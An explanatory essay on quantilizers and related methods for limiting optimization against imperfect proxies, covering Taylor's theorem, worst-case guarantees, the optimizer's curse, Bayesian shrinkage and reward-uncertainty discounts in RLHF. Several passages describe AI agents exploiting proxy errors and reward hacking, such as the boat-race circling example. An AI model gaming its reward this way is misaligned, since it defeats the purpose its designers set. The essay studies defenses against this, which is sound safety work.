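Distrusting the proxy isn't enough to justify quantilizing. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers an agent that knows only that its proxy contains errors. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in expectation, and the agent should maximize the proxy as if it were perfect.

To have a reason not to maximize the proxy, the agent needs to know something about which way the proxy's errors go. Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The true goal might be to make nails, which a powerful maximizer would neglect in favour of cheaper pieces of metal. The mirror image of that goal, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, would cancel the error, but nobody wants it. Once the agent learns that maximizing the proxy would be worse than some default policy, the errors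 no longer cancel and it has reason to do something else. A commenter pointed out that this may not change much, because the agent could find a very different policy that exploits the proxy in some other way.

Knowing that high scores are suspicious doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will do well either. In the favourable case, most actions have mediocre proxy scores and low hidden costs, a smaller group has good scores and low costs, and a tiny group has the highest scores and enormous costs. A quantilizer does well if its slice consists mostly of the second group. The slice fills with mediocre actions if q is too large and contains only the costly ones if q is too small.

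In the unfavourable case, every high-scoring action does hidden harm. Suppose a1, a2 and a3 in the ten-action example each have a true value 9 below their proxy score. The maximizer then gets a true value of 1, the 0.3-quantilizer averages 0, and an agent that samples from γ averages 2.8. The quantilizer does worst because randomizing among the top three actions lowers its average proxy score without reducing the hidden harm. A q between 0.3 and 1 would include some harmless actions, but the main problem is that the proxy is a very poor guide to true value.

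These costs break the example's cost bound, since their average under γ is 2.7 and k is 0.5. But the same pattern can occur within the bound when q is small. With k = 0.5 and q = 0.01, every action in the slice could have a hidden cost of 50.

An alternative is to choose among all actions that score close to the maximum, however rare they are under γ. This excludes mediocre actions but makes it more likely that all the remaining ones are harmful. It works best if the designers can make the top score easy to reach safely, for example by asking for a single paperclip, giving no credit for more, and leaving some steel and simple tools within reach. Many harmless plans would then score about as well as the best one, provided there is an ordinary way to make the paperclip.

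## What objective does a quantilizer maximize?

According to Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer maximizes the expected proxy score U only among rules that respect a certain limit on hidden costs. Once designers assign a value to k, the same mathematics shows that a quantilizer with the right q has the best worst-case guarantee, meaning the highest minimum expected true value across all hidden costs that respect the cost bound. Randomness is not part of either objective. The agent randomizes to limit its exposure to a hidden cost on any one action.

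### Taylor's theorem

Suppose designers know nothing about the hidden costs except that none of them is negative. They can still require the agent to do at most 1/q times as much hidden harm, on average, as the trusted source. Since they don't know which cost function c is the real one, they have to require this for every c:

Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

This looks like infinitely many requirements, but it comes down to one cap per action. Take a cost function that gives one action a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0. The left side is then the probability that the agent takes that action, and the right side is the action's probability under γ, divided by q. The same reasoning works for each action in turn, so for all of them

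P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The caps also imply the original requirement, because multiplying each cap by c(a), which is never negative, and adding the results gives the first inequality. An action the trusted source would never take has a cap of zero.

The designers now want the highest expected U that the caps allow. Suppose a rule gives some probability to a low-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap. Moving a little probability from the first to the second raises expected U and breaks no cap, so the rule was not the best available. The best rule must therefore fill each action to its cap, starting from the top, until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the actions used have a total probability of q under γ, so the best rule is a quantilizer. With q = 0.25 in the ten-action example, each cap is 0.4. The agent takes a1 and a2 with probability 0.4 each, and a3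 with the remaining 0.2.

The averaging argument is still correct, but it compares a mixture with always taking the best single action, and the caps can rule that out. With q = 0.3, the cap on the probability of a1 is 1/3, so the quantilizer cannot always take a1.

A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a short online introduction to quantilizers, worried that an intelligent agent might get around the limit by filling the top of its list with thousands of variations on one dangerous action. The commenter compared this to their children, who earn points for trying new foods and argue that trivial changes to an old food make it new. The caps prevent the agent from doing this if it can't alter γ, because all the variations have to share whatever probability the trusted source gives them.

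Another commenter there considers the theorem the most important part of Taylor's work, more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which is now common in AI training. If designers can specify a policy they know to be safe, and all they know about hidden costs is that they are never negative, they "might as well implement something like quantilization", though both conditions are demanding.

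### From a limit on cost to a guarantee

Taylor's theorem holds for any q, so it can't tell designers which q to use. The cost bound k can. Let R be the largest probability ratio a rule gives to any action. The rule's expected hidden cost is at most R times that of γ, and therefore at most R × k. It can be that high, because the entire hidden cost might be on an action whose ratio is R. The guarantee is therefore

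expected U − k × R.

Whatever R a rule has, Taylor's theorem provides a quantilizer with at least as high an expected U and no larger a ratio. The best guarantee therefore always belongs to some quantilizer, and the designers only have to find its q. In the ten-action example, where k = 0.5, the guarantee is the average proxy score of the top slice minus 0.5/q:

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guarantee |
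|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| 0.4 | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The maximizer (q = 0.1) has a high score but could lose half of it, so it guarantees 5. The imitator (q = 1) also guarantees 5, because its score is low but it could lose little of it.

To find the best q, we can widen the slice as long as the next action's proxy score is higher than the current guarantee, since each such action raises the guarantee. At q = 0.2 the guarantee is 7, so adding a3, which scores 8, raises it to 7.33. Adding a4, which scores 7, would lower it, so the best slice ends with a3.

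If k is below 0.1, the agent gets its best guarantee by maximizing. If k is above 4.5, the proxy is so unreliable that the agent should imitate γ. Between these values, the agent should use some q from 0.2 to 0.9, and q should increase with k. Taylor also considered an agent that can do nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, the agent should act only when its best guarantee is positive, which in this example happens when k is below 5.5.

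### Kosoy's game

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, describes the same calculation as a zero-sum game. The agent chooses its probabilities, and an opponent chooses the hidden costs c, which may average at most k under γ. The agent receives U − c, which the opponent tries to minimize. As in Aaronson's search problem, the opponent may know the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its random draw. The agent's best strategy maximizes expected U minus k times the largest probability ratio. Kosoy has also extended the game to agents that act repeatedly.

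In the ten-action example, the opponent's best play is to put a cost of 2.67 on a1, 1.67 on a2 and 0.67 on a3. These add up to 5, the most the bound allows. All three actions are then worth 7.33, and no other action is worth more than 7. Even an agent that could see these costs could not get more than 7.33, so no rule can guarantee more than the 0.3-quantilizer, which guarantees 7.33.

As with Aaronson's adversary, nobody has to believe that the opponent exists. Someone with more specific beliefs about the hidden costs may have good reason to care less about the worst case.

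### Why the best guarantee rules out domination

Comparing worst cases gives a second, shorter proof that no rule dominates the 0.3-quantilizer in true value. A dominating rule would have to guarantee at least 7.33, and only the 0.3-quantilizer does.

The argument applies to any γ, U and k, as long as the designers consider every assignment within the cost bound possible and the best guarantee is unique. With k = 0.1 in the same example, the hidden costs add up to at most 1, and the maximizer and the 0.2-quantilizer tie for the best guarantee, which is 9. When there are no hidden costs, the maximizer gets 10 and the quantilizer gets 9.5. If a1 has a cost of 1, both get 9. If a2 has that cost instead, the maximizer still gets 10 and the quantilizer gets 9. The maximizer therefore dominates the 0.2-quantilizer.

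### What if the proxy also underrates actions?

So far we have assumed that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrate it. Carey drops this assumption. In Carey's robust reward problem, an action's true value is its proxy reward plus an unknown implicit reward, which can be positive or negative. The agent has human demonstrations, which play the role of γ. The designers know that the average implicit reward of the demonstrated actions is at least −k, and they may also know bounds on the implicit reward of any single action.

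If the proxy can underrate an action by at most b, quantilizers still have the best guarantee, but it falls by a further (1/q − 1) × b, because hidden benefits on some actions allow greater hidden harm on others without changing the average error. In the ten-action example with b = 2, nine actions could each be 2 better than they look while a1 is 23 worse, and the average error under γ would still be only −0.5. The 0.3-quantilizer would then average 2.67. The best choice is now q = 0.7, which guarantees 5.43. Once b is above 4, the agent can do no better than imitate γ, which guarantees 5 whatever b is.

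The result is different if no action can be more than 3 worse than its proxy score but any action could be far better. The maximizer then guarantees 10 − 3 = 7, the imitator still guarantees 5, and the 0.3-quantilizer guarantees only 6. Every action in the quantilizer's slice could have the full loss of 3, as long as some action outside the slice has enough hidden benefit to keep the average under γ acceptable. The maximizer faces the same possible loss but starts from a higher score. If the largest possible loss were 6, the maximizer would guarantee only 4 and imitation would be best.

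Carey concludes that in this setting one should either maximize or imitate. The paper's theorem is worded a little too strongly, because it puts every strategy at or below the guarantees of both maximizing and imitating, and the better of those two exceeds the other's guarantee. The proof supports the weaker claim that no strategy beats the larger guarantee, which is enough for the conclusion.

Limited losses alone don't imply that one should always maximize or imitate, because Carey's result also depends on unlimited hidden benefits. If no action can be better than it looks and none can be more than 3 worse, the total hidden cost of 5 has to fall on at least two actions. The maximizer still guarantees 7, but the 0.3-quantilizer guarantees 7.33.

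If errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of γ has any guarantee, because every other rule takes some action more often than γ does and some other action less often. Suppose a1 is 1,000 worse than it looks and a10 is 1,000 better. The errors cancel for an agent that imitates γ, but the 0.3-quantilizer takes a1 a third of the time and never takes a10, so it loses about 333 on average. Larger errors would make the loss arbitrarily large.

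This result depends on how the designers measure error, so it is less damaging to quantilizers than it sounds. Carey's condition lets hidden benefits offset hidden costs. Kosoy instead suggests averaging only the amounts by which the proxy overrates actions and counting underrated actions as zero. The errors on a1 and a10 cancel by Carey's measure, but by Kosoy's they come to 100 under γ, far above the limit of 0.5. If the designers can establish a limit on Kosoy's measure, underrated actions do no damage, and the original guarantee holds in full. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, similarly notes that the best rule is always a quantilizer when the designers can bound the average distance between proxy and true value.

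Such a limit is harder to obtain, though. Good results from the trusted source show that the benefits of its actions outweigh the harms, but the harms could still be large.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor raised a version of this problem early on. Small actions can have enormous long-run consequences, as in the example of a butterfly whose wings affect the weather. Perhaps most ordinary human actions are either very good or very bad in the end, and people seem harmless only because they can't tell which are which, though a superintelligent agent might be able to.

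Suppose half the actions under γ eventually do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm. Sampling from γ then breaks even on average. So does a quantilizer whose proxy is unrelated to the long-run effects, because its slice contains both kinds of action in equal numbers. But if the harmful actions score higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only those and does 100 units of harm every time, with none of the good that offset the harm under γ. This result is still within the quantilizer's bound, because the average hidden cost under γ, which counts the harm but not the good, is 50, and the bound for q = 0.5 is therefore 100.

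Taylor left open how serious this is in practice. A proxy for a task like making coffee would favor actions with terrible consequences centuries later only by a strange coincidence, but a proxy that rewards influence over the world might well favor them.

### Choosing q

Taylor's original theorem lets designers pick q by deciding how much expected cost they will tolerate. Gillen objects that designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much, and prefers to derive q from evidence about the proxy's accuracy. The standard machine learning tool for this is a generalization bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new data like its training data. Designers could draw policies from γ, have people evaluate the results, and compare their evaluations with the proxy's scores. A bound on the proxy's average error then determines q, much as k does in the table.

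Such limits can be very loose. Gillen mentions a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a program that classifies handwritten digits, when the estimated true error was 1.8%. In the ten-action example, designers who overestimated k by the same factor of nine, as 4.5 instead of 0.5, would choose a q of 0.9 or 1, and the true guarantee would be 5.44 or 5 instead of 7.33. Designers who underestimated k as 0.05 would maximize, which also guarantees 5.

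Rare disasters are a more serious problem. If one action in a million has a hidden cost of a million, it adds 1 to the average cost under γ, yet a test of 1,000 random actions will miss it about 99.9% of the time. Gillen avoids this by assuming true value always lies between 0 and 1, so a very rare action can hardly affect the average. If an agent could do catastrophic harm, its designers would have to score the worst catastrophe as 0, and ordinary differences between good and bad work might then be too small to matter.

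MIRI mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization as a possible way to soften the trade-off between usefulness and risk. The designers would specify a restricted domain in which the agent must have little impact, without requiring little impact overall.

### Why not leave out the very top?

It seems odd for a quantilizer to include the highest-scoring actions if those are the suspicious ones. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Altair (2023) suggested sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead, or even always taking the 99th-percentile action.

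Under Taylor's assumptions, both changes lower the guarantee. The cost bound does not imply that high-scoring actions are more suspicious, so as far as the designers know, the hidden cost is as likely to be on one action as another. In the ten-action example, dropping a1 and sampling from a2, a3 and a4 lowers the average score from 9 to 8 and leaves the largest expected hidden cost at 1.67, so the guarantee falls from 7.33 to 6.33. Always taking a2 guarantees only 4, which is less than the maximizer guarantees, because it also concentrates all the risk on one action and a2 has a lower score than the maximizer's choice.

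Leaving out the top-scoring action, a1, makes sense if the designers know more about it. Suppose they learn that its score could be too high by 4, beyond the costs the bound already covers. They can then count on a score of only 6 for a1, which puts it below a4. The best rule now samples from a2, a3 and a4 and guarantees 6.33, whereas the original 0.3-quantilizer guarantees 6. The new rule is itself a quantilizer that uses scores adjusted for the extra doubt about a1.

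Gillen found the same effect in a richer model, where the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and a limit on how wrong that distribution can be about the true utility function under γ. The agent maximizes its worst-case expected value over all the utility functions that fit the limit. The best rule is often exactly a quantilizer, but when the value estimates for the highest-scoring policies are too noisy, the best rule leaves those policies out.

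Randomizing may be unnecessary. In a reply to Altair, Gillen considers a proxy that equals true value plus random noise. An agent that knows how the value and the noise are distributed can work out the best percentile and take the action at that percentile every time, though small mistakes about the distributions can change the answer considerably. Gillen isn't "super happy" with the usual reasons for assuming the worst case, and suspects that the 99th-percentile action would be fine under slightly different assumptions.

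Another reply is that a 99th-percentile action is good enough for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer. People almost never do anything that cures cancer, so an agent would have to do something improbable under γ to cure it, and designers who want a cure can't also forbid improbable actions.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

One critic accepts Taylor's mathematics but denies that quantilizers offer anything new. The critic argues that a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ gets about the same proxy score as a maximizer that must describe its plan in roughly n bits, so q = 1/1,024 amounts to a limit of about ten bits. MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea, so the critic regards quantilizers as a failure.

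The argument works in both directions. Suppose γ is a distribution over strategies that produces any strategy with an n-bit description about once in 2ⁿ draws. The best strategy with an n-bit description then has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, so a quantilizer whose slice is no larger than that will always do at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, a fixed pseudorandom program can draw a long numbered list of strategies from γ. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the quantilizer's top slice, so one will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. The maximizer can specify it by its number, which takes n bits plus a few more.

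This seems right as a claim about proxy scores. Gillen also measures how hard the agent optimizes by the number of times 1 must be halved to reach q, and roughly compares a 0.001-quantilizer to a one-in-a-thousand human. But two agents with equal proxy scores can cause very different amounts of hidden harm. The maximizer with the fixed list takes the same plan every time, so if that plan is secretly harmful, the full harm occurs every time. If it drew a new random list for each decision, it would be doing best-of-n sampling, which does limit the probability ratio.

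The objection also assumes a γ that nobody would choose for safety. Suppose people operate a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. An agent that learns to imitate them can serve as γ, and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 will then make coffee reliably if its proxy recognizes success. This is indeed roughly equivalent to letting a very intelligent agent send two bits, but those bits can only select among things a human operator might have done. If γ consisted of random motor commands, almost no action would make coffee. The quantilizer would need a tiny q to make any, which is roughly equivalent to sending many more bits, and a message that long could describe a great many other plans.

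## Would a maximizer that discounts its proxy do better?

A quantilizer deals with an unreliable proxy by choosing at random among several actions. An agent that can estimate how much its proxy overrates each action can instead subtract that amount and take the action with the highest corrected score. Decision analysts developed a correction of this kind well before anyone proposed quantilizers, because the highest score tends to be too high even when the proxy accounts for everything that matters.

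### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen project will usually be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors in each average out to zero. This is because picking the highest estimate favours projects whose value happened to be overestimated.

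The proof takes one line in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Let a* be the action with the highest estimate U and a′ the action with the highest true value V. Then

U(a*) − V(a*) ≥ U(a*) − V(a′) ≥ U(a′) − V(a′).

The first step holds because a′ has the highest true value, and the second because a* has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero, since the estimate for a′ is unbiased and the errors don't affect which action is truly best. The first difference, which is the agent's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

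If three options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. With ten options it is 1.54 times. Real differences between the options reduce it. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.)

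An agent can be disappointed and still have chosen well. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where the "curse" is an overly optimistic estimate rather than a wrong decision. If the three options really are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking the one with the highest estimate.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the agent believed about the true values before it saw any estimates. Suppose the prior is normal with mean μ and variance s², and the proxy score u is the true value v plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance e². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given u is proportional to

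exp(−(v − μ)²/2s²) × exp(−(u − v)²/2e²).

The first factor favours values near μ, and the second favours values near u. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (v − μ)/s² = (u − v)/e². Solving for v gives the expected true value:

E[V | u] = μ + s²/(s² + e²) × (u − μ).

The fraction s²/(s² + e²) is called the shrinkage factor because it shrinks the distance between the score and the prior mean. It is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

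Suppose the true values of ten options have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors in their scores also have a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the highest of the ten averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. The shrinkage factor is 1/2, so the option with that score has an average true value of about 1.09. An agent that believed the raw scores would, on average, expect twice as much as it got.

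A maximizer that halves every proxy score picks the same option as one that takes the scores at face value. More generally, if the options share a prior and their scores are equally noisy, shrinking the scores toward the prior mean changes the agent's expectations but not its choice. Unequal noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose the prior for each option's true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is also normal. A score of 4 with a noise variance of 9 is multiplied by 1/10, which gives an expected true value of 0.4. A score of 2 with a noise variance of 1 is multiplied by 1/2, which gives an expected true value of 1, so the agent should prefer the option with the lower score.

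A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is reliably labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by about 20 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets only 45 coins, because the commenter produced all nine unreliable labels by adding random errors to 45.

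The status quo often has the most reliable score of any option, so shrinkage can also help an agent decide when not to act. Suppose the status quo is worth 0, proposed changes are worth −1 on average, and both variances are 1. A change then has a positive expected value only if its score is above 1. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a similar situation. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. After the first rewrite, most proposals made performance worse. With 16 questions, the best-scoring rewrite's real advantage over the average of its batch was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Shrinkage reduced the average overstatement from 5 percentage points to under 1.

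That is good evidence that the formula corrects estimates well, but weaker evidence that the correction leads to better choices. Over complete runs, a Bayesian acceptance rule based on the same model did no better than keeping whatever scored higher.

### The Bayesian case against quantilizing

An agent with a probability distribution over hidden costs can calculate the expected cost of each action and subtract it from the proxy score. Each action then has an expected true value of U(a) − E[c(a)], so by the averaging argument some single action is at least as good in expectation as any quantilizer.

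That is why a1 beat the 0.3-quantilizer by 9.5 to 8.5 when each of the ten actions was equally likely to have the hidden loss of 5. Each action's expected loss was therefore 0.5, and an equal discount doesn't change the ranking, just as equal noise doesn't. If the agent had more reason to suspect the high-scoring actions than the others, it might prefer a2 or a5 to a1, but it would still have no reason to randomize.

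A discounting maximizer can also avoid suspiciously high scores. Suppose the prior over true value has mean 0 and variance 1, and each score's noise variance is equally likely to be 1 or 99. An option that scores 2 has an expected true value of about 0.73, while one that scores 6 has an expected true value of only about 0.06. If the noise were low, a score of 6 would be more than four standard deviations above average, so it is strong evidence that the noise is high. An agent choosing between the two should take the option that scored 2.

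*AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* finds the same pattern when each action's noise level comes from a continuous distribution. Expected true value is highest at fairly low positive scores and falls back towards the prior mean at very high ones. In another of the report's examples, the errors come from several sources with different averages, and expected true value rises and falls more than once as the score increases. A quantilizer does poorly in such a case because it samples from everything above a cutoff, while a Bayesian agent can choose the score with the highest expected true value.

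In these examples, however, the agent knows the true distribution of values and errors, which nobody can give to a real agent.

### Wrong where the search ends up

An agent doesn't need perfect beliefs to choose well. In the choice between scores of 4 and 2, it will rank the options correctly if it believes the first score's noise variance is above 3. But if it has seen only ordinary actions, all with a noise variance of 1, and assumes this holds for every action, it will value the first option at 2, choose it, and get 0.4 on average.

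This kind of mistake is likely because a search for high scores tends to lead away from the actions people have already evaluated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated a program that uses past data to match refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. In the simulation, no way of matching people could beat random assignment. A standard method still predicted employment gains of around 60%, even though its model was accurate and stable on past data. Small biases in the model became large once the program selected assignments that exploited them.

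Shrinkage itself is one source of those biases. Bastani and colleagues construct an example with ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce, just as a normal prior with a mean of zero would. If ordinary actions are worth −1 and a rarely tried action is worth −10, this pull can make the rarely tried action look like the best one available. Shrinkage protects an agent from untested actions only if the prior mean for those actions is low enough. The simulation shows that discounting can fail, but not that quantilizing would have done better, because it doesn't compare the optimizer with a softer rule.

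Other statisticians share this worry about priors. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large online experiments, note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the agent reports only the winners.

Demski once thought that Bayesian reasoning fully solved the optimizer's curse, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. An agent can keep updating on evidence and still overestimate its best options if none of the hypotheses in its prior is true. Demski suggests requiring the agent to be calibrated, meaning that it notices and corrects systematic errors. If options with estimates above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated agent will lower such estimates in future. But this works only for estimates that come up often enough to check,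 and the most extreme ones are too rare.

Including the true utility function among the hypotheses may not be enough either. Suppose an agent gives it a weight of 0.4 and gives two wrong ones 0.3 each. All three assign 0.55 to an ordinary plan. Both wrong functions assign 1 to a strange plan and the true one assigns it 0, so its weighted average is 0.6. The agent chooses the strange plan even though it considers the true function more likely than either of the others. Demski observes that, in the worst case, a utility function needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any influence on the choice. Candidates that all fit the same evidence should agree about a lot, which makes the worst case less likely. But they have the most room to disagree about plans unlike any that people have evaluated.

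A commenter replied that a good Bayesian agent would ask its overseers about a plan like this before carrying it out, since their answer would be very informative. Asking should help a lot, but Demski responded that questions take time and effort and eventually stop being worth asking, after which the agent will optimize hard for whatever mixture of hypotheses is left.

The quantilizer also depends on an assumption, the cost bound k, but this concerns average behavior under γ. Designers can collect evidence about it by sampling from γ, although they might miss rare disasters. To rely on a discounting maximizer, they need to know how wrong the proxy is about the particular actions the maximizer finds, which may be actions nobody has tried.

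### The least favourable prior

The opponent's best play in Kosoy's game can also serve as a prior. An agent with this prior believes that the hidden cost of 5 is on a1 with probability 0.533, on a2 with probability 0.333 and on a3 with probability 0.133. The expected costs match the opponent's, so all three actions are again worth 7.33. Statisticians call this a least favourable prior, because the highest expected value available to an agent that knows its prior is lower under this one than under any other that satisfies the cost bound.

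The 0.3-quantilizer is a Bayes choice under this prior, meaning that nothing has a higher expected true value. But a1, a2 and a3 are each Bayes choices too, as is any mixture of the three, so someone who held these beliefs would have no reason to prefer the quantilizer to always taking a1.

Holding exactly these beliefs would also be a strange coincidence, since the suspicion of each action has to cancel its lead in proxy score. If we move one percentage point of probability from a3 to a1, the expected value of a1 becomes 7.28 and that of a3 becomes 7.38, so a maximizer takes a3 every time. If the loss turns out to be on a3, the maximizer gets 3, while the quantilizer averages 7.33.

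The reason to randomize is therefore to protect against having the wrong prior, and that reason can't be derived from any single prior. A strict Bayesian would say that the prior should already include any such doubts. The arithmetic can't settle whether it can be rational to care about the worst case separately, which is a question about ambiguity.

### Setting the softness from the proxy's error

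In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposes a compromise between the two approaches, in which the agent optimizes less when its beliefs about the true utility function are less reliable.

The agent starts with a fixed distribution over utility functions, which it may have learned from people's ratings of completed tasks. For any policy, this distribution gives a probability density over the policy's possible values. If the density at the true value is low, the agent's beliefs about that policy were badly wrong. Gillen measures this error as minus the logarithm of the density at the true value, and assumes that a generalization bound gives the designers a limit B on the average error under γ.

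Taylor's inequality then limits the error for other ways of choosing a policy. Because the error can be negative, Gillen first adds a constant C that makes it zero or more. If a way of choosing makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, its average error plus C is at most (B + C)/q. Optimizing harder requires a smaller q, which loosens the limit. The agent then has to guard against the worst of a larger set of utility functions, and at some point the extra score no longer makes up for the larger possible error.

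In the ten-action example, where the cost bound k corresponds to B, the best q rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as k rises from 0.25 to 2. Given evidence that the proxy was less reliable, a discounting maximizer might switch actions, but it would still put all its probability on one.

Gillen argues that it is easier to teach an agent when to be uncertain than to teach it everything people value. A rule as simple as "be less certain about situations unlike the training data" might be enough. This seems plausible, but the rule depends on how the agent judges similarity, and it might treat a dangerous plan as familiar because the plan resembles safe ones in most respects.

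One commenter objected that almost any method of restraining optimization is the best response to some worst-case problem, so the important question is which worst-case problem matches the one the designers face. Gillen agreed, and claimed that the right problem is avoiding selection for errors in the proxy and that designers can measure B. Another commenter thought people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little harder. Gillen hopes that a q derived from evidence will be less tempting to change than one chosen by hand, but commercial pressure could just as easily lead people to choose an optimistic B.

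### Discounting uncertain rewards

AI researchers now use similar discounts when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that the reward model should output a probability distribution for each response instead of a single score. The developers can then turn this distribution into one adjusted reward, for instance by imagining an opponent who makes the distribution worse but pays a price for changing it. If the reward is normal with mean m and variance σ², and the opponent pays λ for each unit of KL divergence, the adjusted reward is

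m − σ²/2λ.

With λ = 1, a reward of 4 with a variance of 9 becomes −0.5, and a reward of 2 with a variance of 1 becomes 1.5, so the ranking reverses, as it did with shrinkage. But shrinkage can raise a low score because it pulls noisy scores towards the average, whereas this penalty always lowers the score.

Being pessimistic about each action separately doesn't give an agent a reason to randomize. In one of Ben-Haim's models, meant for people who have no prior, each option's true value could be anywhere within some distance of its estimate. In the worst case every option is at the bottom of its range, so a mixture is worth the average of its options' lowest values, which can't exceed the best of them. Randomizing helps when a single limit applies to all the errors together. Suppose two options both have an estimated value of 1, and the squares of their errors add up to at most 1. Either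 option alone could be worth 0, but an equal mixture is worth at least 0.29, because the options can't both be worth 0. The quantilizer's cost bound is also a shared limit. Designers who know only how wrong each score could be should therefore discount each score and maximize, while those who know only the average error have a reason to quantilize.

To use a discount, developers also have to measure the uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common method is an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points. The uncertainty is measured by how much their rewards for the same response differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) avoids running several models by training one to predict a range for each reward. It calibrates the ranges on examples held out from training and gives less weight to responses with wide ranges.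 The calibration is reliable for responses like those examples, but training the language model can push it towards quite different ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports the most impressive results. Its method discounts rewards when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when simulated human annotators do. In simple grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, it reduced reward hacking (high proxy reward for behavior that defeats the real purpose) by up to 93.6%. The method relies on an explicit assumption that the proxy's error is small wherever the measured uncertainty is small.

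That assumption fails when every model and every annotator misses the same thing. Neth makes this objection to using several proxies at once, since they may all fail to measure a feature that matters. In the boat race, for example, every model in an ensemble trained to predict points would predict a very high score for circling to hit the same boosts. With no disagreement between the models, there would be no discount, and a maximizer would go on circling. A quantilizer based on human players would seldom do so, because people who are trying to win a race rarely drive in circles.

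## Can uncertainty without known probabilities justify randomizing?

A discounting maximizer needs a probability for every possible pattern of hidden costs, but its designers may have too little evidence to settle on one set of probabilities. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity," and many deny that a rational agent has to pick a distribution anyway. If they are right, the first assumption of the averaging argument fails, and an agent may gain by randomizing.

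### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays 1 if correct and nothing otherwise.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour it is. No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think the same of black, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Ellsberg argued that reasonable people make such choices deliberately and stand by them after reflection. Savage made them himself when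 Ellsberg tested him, even though they violate Savage's own axioms.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin can remove the difference between the urns. Someone who bets on red if a fair coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails has a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is the same chance the known urn offers. Raiffa meant this as a criticism of people who would pay extra for the known urn, but it also suggests how randomizing could help an agent that can't assign probabilities.

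### Maximin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known rule for such an agent. It has a set C of priors instead of a single one. It works out the expected utility of an option f under each prior P in the set and keeps the lowest:

value of f = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The agent then takes the option with the highest value. Suppose the bettor thinks the probability of red, p, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Bets on red and black are each worth 0.3. Raiffa's coin gives 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p, so it is worth 0.5.

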